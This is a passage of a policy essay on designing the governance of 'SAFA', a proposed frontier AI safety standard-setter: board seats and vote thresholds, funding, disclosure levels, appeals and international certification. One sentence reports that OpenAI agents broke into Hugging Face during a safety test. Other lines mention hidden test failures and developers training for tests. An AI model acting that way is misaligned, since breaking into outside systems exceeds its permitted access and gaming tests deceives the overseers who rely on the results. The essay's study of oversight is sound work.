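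SAFA would also find it harder than WADA to expel a member. WADA could exclude Russia and still have nearly all of its other members, whereas SAFA would lose a third of its founders.

The founders would have power over SAFA because they could withhold money. When the United States stopped paying WADA, the agency lost less than 8% of its budget but still had to cut research. If the three companies split SAFA's costs equally, any one of them could cut SAFA's income by a third by leaving. SAFA could take away a non-paying company's vote, as WADA did, but a company that no longer wanted to fund SAFA might not care about losing its vote.

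**Exposure by journalists** would not depend on the founders' permission. The report about dismissed safety warnings at OpenAI is the same kind of exposure. But reporters could hardly have uncovered the Russian scheme without the Stepanovs and Rodchenkov, who took serious personal risks to describe it. An AI tester who broke a non-disclosure agreement might lose her job or face a lawsuit. Exposure can also come too late. The article about the Chinese swimmers appeared almost three years after the Tokyo Olympics, and the swimmers kept their medals. People might learn about a dangerous model's hidden test failure only after somebody had used the model in an attack.

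**A public official with jurisdiction** could be the most useful of these pressures if SAFA became a charity or public benefit corporation. An attorney general could then demand its records and require it to follow its stated purpose, but could not easily make it set a stricter pass mark. Officials also have some direct power over one founder, OpenAI. In 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware could obtain safety commitments from OpenAI before it reorganised its business because a non-profit controlled it. They have no comparable power over Google. The founders would also choose where to set up SAFA and what legal form it takes, which would largely determine whether any such official could supervise it.

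## Procedures a frontier AI safety standard-setter would need

The founders who choose SAFA's home and legal form will presumably also write its bylaws. They can borrow some of the rules from ICANN, WADA, Codex and Basel, but frontier AI differs from domain names, sport, food and banking in ways that affect nearly every procedure.

### What is different about AI

A handful of companies hold most of the knowledge about frontier AI. In a Council on Foreign Relations article on designing an AI regulator, Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy expect the regulator's scarcest resource to be people who can test frontier models properly, because so many of them work for private companies. Nguyen and Tabassi were senior AI officials at the National Security Agency and the standards agency NIST, so they know the shortage from the government's side. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance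 of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, sees one advantage in this concentration, because a government can keep track of a few large firms without a huge increase in staff.

Models also change within months. Ball points out that developers adjust them almost weekly. He adds that many legal thresholds would have missed the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem step by step, because lawmakers designed the thresholds before such models existed. He would therefore regulate the company rather than the model. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues warn that an international body would find it hard to keep its standards up to date.

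Test results can be hazardous, and even a standard can reveal sensitive information. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, give the example of a rule that covers any model trained with more than a certain amount of computing. As algorithms improve, developers need less computing to reach the same ability, so whoever updates the rule has to know how efficient the best algorithms are. They may be able to work this out from the computing used and the test scores, without seeing the algorithms.

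The leading states are also rivals. Trager and colleagues note that the great powers had a common interest in nuclear inspections because none wanted more countries to have nuclear weapons. But an inspector of AI companies might learn secrets that her own government would want.

### Paying for tests without buying the pass mark

In their article, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy propose separating the work on definitions, equipment and evaluations, which would keep AI companies from funding the definitions. The companies would pay for the shared testing equipment, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering organisation. Institutions with a record of serving the public would carry out the evaluations. The article suggests pairing RAND, which has long experience of classified research, with a civil-liberties group such as the Center for Democracy & Technology.

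German banks' risk estimates were lower when their capital requirements depended on those estimates, so a developer should not produce the test results that determine whether it may release a model. Company funding is less risky when it pays for computers that every tester uses, although someone independent should still check that the equipment works.

Finding neutral money would be harder. A grant from the OpenAI Foundation would hardly be neutral, and a single government could cut off its grant when it disliked a decision. But defining the pass marks should be the cheapest of the three jobs, since it needs experts and meetings more than computing power. If ten governments shared the cost equally and one withdrew, the group would lose a tenth of its income, and WADA has survived a loss of about that size.

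Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy want companies to commit money and model access for testing together for several years, so that they cannot quietly withdraw either. SAFA could write a contract under which a company that stops paying or refuses access loses its vote and the certificates for all its models. It could also collect a year's fees in advance, so that a founder's departure would not immediately cut its income.

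The access should include models that a company uses only internally. A review 30 days before release comes too late if a model causes harm while its developer is still testing it. 李 reports that during a safety test, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share code and models.

SAFA would also need rules for its staff. Ball suggests making them sell their shares in AI companies, keeping people who recently worked in the industry off the board, and limiting their share of the staff. If these rules applied to everyone, SAFA could have few people able to run the tests. Applying the strictest rules only to people who set pass marks or decide cases would be more practical. David Friedberg, a venture capitalist on the working group's list of possible leaders, would then have to sell any stake in a frontier developer before taking such a post. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy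 add that testers need stable careers and scholarships, so that they do not treat the job as a route to working for a developer.

### Fifteen seats

The board's voting rules matter as much as its membership. Suppose the board has 15 members and all of them vote for or against a proposal. If passing it takes a simple majority of eight votes, eight opponents are needed to block it, but if passing it takes a two-thirds majority of ten, six are enough.

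| Industry seats | Votes needed to pass | Outside votes industry needs to pass a proposal | Outside votes industry needs to block one | What outsiders need to pass a proposal against industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 | 3 | 3 | Eight of the ten outsiders |
| 5 | 10 | 5 | 1 | All ten outsiders |
| 7 | 8 | 1 | 1 | All eight outsiders |
| 7 | 10 | 3 | None | Impossible without 2 industry votes |
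| 8 | 8 | None | None | Impossible without 1 industry vote |
| 8 | 10 | 2 | None | Impossible without 3 industry votes |

With seven industry seats, outsiders would still outnumber the companies by one. But under a simple majority, the companies would need one ally to pass or block anything. The outsiders could overrule them only by voting unanimously. A two-thirds rule would make this worse, because the companies could then block any tightening of a test on their own.

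Giving industry five seats and requiring more votes for some decisions than for others would probably work better. The board would need eight votes to make a test stricter but ten to make one easier or to change its own composition, so the companies would have to persuade at least five outsiders to do either of the latter. If a proposal made a test stricter for one danger and easier for another, the board should vote on the two parts separately.

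Large firms sometimes use demanding rules to keep out smaller rivals, and the five companies and three outsiders could adopt an expensive test mainly for that reason. SAFA should publish an estimate of what each new test would cost a small developer and explain why a cheaper test would not detect the same danger. It could also use the shared equipment to test small developers' models for free.

The thresholds should be based on all 15 seats, not just the members present. If three outsiders missed a meeting and a majority of those present could decide, seven votes would be enough, and the companies would need two allies instead of three. Each member should have a deputy, and SAFA should pay the members who have no employer to cover their time.

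Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy want seats for allied governments and public-interest organisations, and Trager and colleagues would also include countries without frontier developers. The ten outside seats could go to three independent scientists, three public-interest organisations, three governments and one representative elected by developers' employees. Industry members should have no vote on who fills these seats, because whoever controls nominations can weaken a public majority without changing its size.

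The founders should not hold the industry seats permanently. Trager and colleagues describe how the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, reserves board seats for the ten countries with the most advanced nuclear technology at the time. SAFA could similarly give its industry seats to the current leading developers and reserve one for a developer of open models. The IAEA's outgoing board decides which countries qualify. Doing the same at SAFA would let companies judge their competitors, so the scientists should decide instead.

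### Publishing in layers

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy propose three levels of disclosure: a public rating, findings that only the developer sees, and classified details of dangerous abilities. They want SAFA's equivalent to settle these levels before the first classified finding, because officials tend to classify more and more without set limits. A small group with security clearance would pass on intelligence about real threats to improve the tests, but the government would not write the tests.

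A rating alone would explain little. The hospital with the old computers could not tell from a pass for cybersecurity whether anyone had tested an attack on equipment like its own. The public level should also include the dangers the testers looked for, how long they searched, the pass mark and how uncertain they were. The board should say publicly when a pass mark depends on a judgement about acceptable risk, since the Codex disputes showed that scientific agreement does not settle such questions.

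Two of SAFA's founders have already promised something similar. Signatories of the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and create a shared public collection. Nine governments and nine companies signed, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Google, the United States and China did not. The collection could include testers' methods for attacking models, but SAFA should add these only after replacing the tests that use them, so that developers cannot train for tests still in use.

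Developers may reasonably object that every extra reader makes a leak more likely, particularly as foreign spies would want SAFA's findings. Trager and colleagues suggest copying the IAEA's methods for handling intelligence from governments. The IAEA makes staff sign confidentiality agreements, punishes breaches, lets few people see the material and hears the most sensitive parts in private briefings. SAFA could also test models on the developers' own computers, so that it never had to store copies of them.

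Even then, some governments and companies would hold information back. Trager and colleagues would sometimes let a state recommend a standard without explaining its technical basis. This would be useful in an emergency, but it is a very weak way to justify a standard, because nobody could tell whether the secret was about a weapon or a company's commercial advantage. At least two cleared reviewers from outside the industry should see the explanation, and a rule that SAFA cannot explain publicly should expire sooner than others.

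### Appeals that outsiders can afford

SAFA's decisions also need independent review, which people should be able to request before they have suffered damage. Anyone who commented on a proposal and could plausibly be harmed by the danger in question should be able to appeal, as should established public-interest organisations. They should be able to challenge both a new test and a decision to pass a particular model. Others need the right to challenge a pass because developers will rarely complain that SAFA was too lenient with them. When athletes could not appeal an important lenient decision, WADA let it stand.

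A permanent panel would hear these cases, and a public agency, not SAFA or its founders, would choose the members. Some should be scientists, so that the panel does not have to rely entirely on the parties' experts. The companies' fees would go into a separate fund for outsiders who have a serious case but can't afford to bring it. Namecheap's case against ICANN cost about $856,000 before lawyers' fees. Five such cases a year would cost about $4.3 million, which Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could easily afford.

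The panel should be able to cancel a decision and order a new one within 30 days. If SAFA repeated the decision without answering the panel's criticisms, the public agency would decide instead. Without this step, SAFA could lose a case and then approve its own conduct again, much as ICANN's Board did over .web.

### One test from proposal to appeal

The deadlines in this example are invented. Suppose SAFA uses written questions to test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Its staff propose adding a practical test, in which beginners do harmless laboratory work with and without the model's help.

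| Step | Ordinary version | Urgent version |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Day 0: staff publish the draft and the evidence that is safe to release | Day 0: staff show the evidence to the board and two cleared outside reviewers |
| Comments | Until day 30 | Reviewers report on day 1. The public comments later |
| Reasons | Day 45: staff publish replies and a revised draft | Day 5: staff publish as much of the reasoning as is safe |
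| Board vote | Day 52 | Day 2 |
| Public agency can stop the change | Until day 66 | Until day 5 |
| Change takes effect | Day 66 | Day 2 |
| Last day to appeal | Day 87 | Day 12 |
| Panel appointed | Day 92 | Day 14 |
| Arguments end | Day 112 | Day 21 |
| Panel's ruling | Day 126 | Day 28 |
| Expiry | None, but SAFA reviews the test every three months | Day 90, unless the board renews it |

In the ordinary version, a public-health association comments on day 20 that all the beginners in SAFA's trial were biology students. They already knew some of the techniques, so the trial may understate how much the model would help someone with no training. SAFA's replies on day 45 do not mention this. The board adopts the practical part anyway, and the association appeals on day 80.

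The panel rules on day 126 that SAFA ignored a serious objection. The board has until day 156 to answer it and vote again. Meanwhile the practical part stays in force, because removing it would leave only the weaker written test. SAFA might recruit different beginners or find evidence that the students made no difference. The association can force SAFA to deal with the objection, but not to choose a particular pass mark.

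The urgent procedure would apply if testers found that a model already on sale gave beginners dangerous help that the written test had missed. The board could require the practical part within two days. Staff would have to start the ordinary procedure by day 10, which would let them finish by day 76, two weeks before the urgent rule expired. If they needed longer, the board could renew the urgent rule once for another 90 days, but only with ten votes and a published reason.

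The expiry date would protect against a repeat of the government's June freeze on Anthropic's models. It would also discourage a board from calling a rule urgent just to avoid public comment. If an urgent rule affected only one company's model, that company's competitors should not vote on it.

The ordinary version takes 66 days, which fits within the three months Hassabis suggests between revisions, and SAFA could use the existing test in the meantime. AI companies will probably still complain that even this is too slow. The appeal is a more serious problem, because the panel would not rule until after the next revision was due. Its ruling should therefore cover any later test with the same fault.

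The deadlines might also slip, as they did in ICANN's best-known cases. SAFA could do better with a permanent panel and a complete file of comments and replies, though 39 days from the appeal deadline to the ruling is still ambitious. Leaving the stricter test in force would at least keep a delay from exposing the public to more danger. But it would sometimes keep a safe and useful model off the market, which could also harm people if doctors were waiting for it.

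### Ball's market for private regulators

These procedures require a public agency. According to Fortune, the SEC is the only US federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations and oversee them. The government could therefore use the SEC, which has experience as a supervisor but knows little about AI, or ask Congress to give similar powers to another agency.

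Ball proposes a new commission that would license several private bodies to set standards for AI developers. A developer could choose one of these bodies or stay out of the scheme. The commission's members would include officials, such as the head of NIST and the president's science adviser, and people from outside the government appointed by Congress and the president.

The private body would audit the developer once a year and certify it if it met the standards. In return, people could not sue the developer for harm that a user caused by misusing its model, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Ball took much of the idea from a paper by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark. As Ball discloses, Clark co-founded Anthropic, which the scheme would cover.

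Ball expects competition among regulators to produce better and cheaper ways of checking models. Competition could also make regulators lenient, since developers would choose who checked them. To prevent this, the commission could revoke a negligent regulator's licence, and every developer it had certified would lose its legal protection. Developers would then have a reason to choose a stricter regulator, because under a lax one they could lose their protection after a disaster caused by another company's model.

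This is a clever safeguard, but companies may not believe the threat. With so few frontier developers, one private body might certify half of them, and the commission would hesitate to expose half the industry to lawsuits at once. Ball would deny the commission broad powers to make rules because he worries about political interference. But powers short of closing a body down can be useful. The SEC, for example, could order FINRA's predecessor to put more outsiders on its board.

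The legal protection would also hurt the hospital if a criminal used a certified model to attack its computers, because the hospital would lose its claim against the developer unless it could prove something worse than ordinary carelessness. Ball compares AI to electricity and telephones, whose suppliers are generally not liable when customers misuse them. He adds that only about half the money awarded in injury lawsuits reaches the victims, compared with an estimated 85% under the American compensation scheme for vaccine injuries.

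Those figures are a better argument for a compensation fund than for taking away the hospital's claim. Ball also suggests a milder version, in which courts would presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. This would still reward developers for joining, and the hospital could still win its case.

A public agency supervising SAFA should therefore have powers short of closing it. It should be able to approve bylaw changes, stop a bad test, demand records and order new board elections. Congress should also set a date by which SAFA must have working tests, after which the agency would write its own. Otherwise the promise of an industry standard could postpone regulation for years, as it did in offshore drilling. Because a president could pressure the agency, it should have to publish its reasons, and courts should be able to review them.

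### Certifying countries

An American agency would not resolve foreign governments' distrust of a US-based standard-setter. Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. It would check whether a country had adopted minimum standards and could enforce them. Each government would supervise its own developers, so foreign inspectors would not need access to the most advanced companies' secrets.

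They suggest, as an example of national rules, licences for companies, large data centres and models trained with more than 10<sup>24</sup> calculations. Smaller countries that could not afford their own experts could ask the international organisation to check their companies.

Participating countries would refuse to import products made with AI from an uncertified country, and could also stop selling it advanced chips. Similarly, the US Federal Aviation Administration checks whether other governments meet international safety standards, and can ban a country's airlines from the United States if its government does not. Trager and colleagues also cite research finding that treaties with a trade component were much more likely to achieve their aims.

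Under this proposal, a country would have to write these trade restrictions into its own laws to be certified. Governments normally have to find the political will to punish a country that breaks an agreement, but here the punishment would be automatic, and they would have to act to prevent it.

Trager and colleagues' proposal would probably assess results as well as written rules, an important improvement on the Basel Committee's reviews, which compare only written rules. Their model is the Financial Action Task Force, which judges countries' measures against money laundering by 11 practical outcomes. But their scheme might have the same difficulty with powerful members as the Basel Committee's. If the United States failed its assessment, many countries would find it very costly to stop buying products made with American AI. Trager and colleagues admit that the departure of a few large markets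 could weaken or even end the arrangement.

Trade restrictions would help with developers that move to a country with laxer rules, because they would still want to sell to customers in the countries they had left. Hassabis's condition for entering the US market would have a similar effect. Countries that export chips could agree not to supply a buyer that another member had refused, as members of some export-control groups already do. None of this would stop people from downloading an open model, so the tests would need to take place before its release.

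Some states would refuse to join anything based in the United States. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy expect reluctance even from American allies in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo. Seats on the board might reassure these allies. China is unlikely to let SAFA examine its best models, even if it is offered board seats. But SAFA could publish its definitions and pass marks, and a Chinese regulator could apply them without admitting American inspectors.

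Other countries would then have to decide whether to trust the Chinese results. They might first accept a shared test on an ordinary model, with laboratories on both sides comparing scores. That would reveal differences in method without exposing either side's best technology, but it could not prove that China was honestly reporting the results for its most advanced models. China would have the same doubt about American results.

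Ball sees no current path to a global regulator and wants the United States to build something that other countries could copy later. Trager and colleagues would also accept starting with a few states. The two approaches could be combined. A supervised American body could work with testers in Britain, Japan and other willing countries now, and an international organisation could later certify the national systems. Ho and colleagues suggest that sharing access to advanced AI might persuade more countries to take part. A country with no frontier developer might value that access more than one vote on a board in California.

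### SAFA against this design

SAFA's planned rules for incident reports and outside auditors would be useful, and several candidates for its senior posts come from outside the three companies. The table compares what the press has reported with the procedures above.

| Procedure | SAFA as reported | What the founders could do before launch |
|---|---|---|
| Seats and votes | Names for senior posts, but no voting rules | Take no more than five of 15 seats and let outsiders fill the rest |
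| Separate funding | No published arrangement | Leave pass marks to a group that takes no industry money |
| Publication | No reported duty | Promise replies to comments and public reasons for each test |
| Emergency rules | None reported | Give every urgent rule an expiry date |
| Review | No reported appeals against SAFA | Pay for a permanent panel and outsiders' cases |
| Model access | Support for outside testing before release, but no reported guarantee | Sign contracts that cover internal models |
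| Public backstop | No government oversight | Ask a public agency to approve the bylaws |

The founders could adopt most of these procedures without a new law. They could write expiry dates into the bylaws in an afternoon, while a permanent appeals panel might take several months to set up. The public backstop is an exception because, although the founders could give an agency a contractual right to approve SAFA's bylaws, only a legislature could let it order changes they had never agreed to.

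Some of the founders may still want a government role. Stan reports that OpenAI has asked the US government to lead a push for global standards on AI systems that improve themselves. In the Paris Declaration, OpenAI and Anthropic accepted safety standards that national authorities establish or recognise, "under the oversight of those authorities". If SAFA launches without a public authority behind it, following its standards will count towards the two companies' promise only once a government recognises them.
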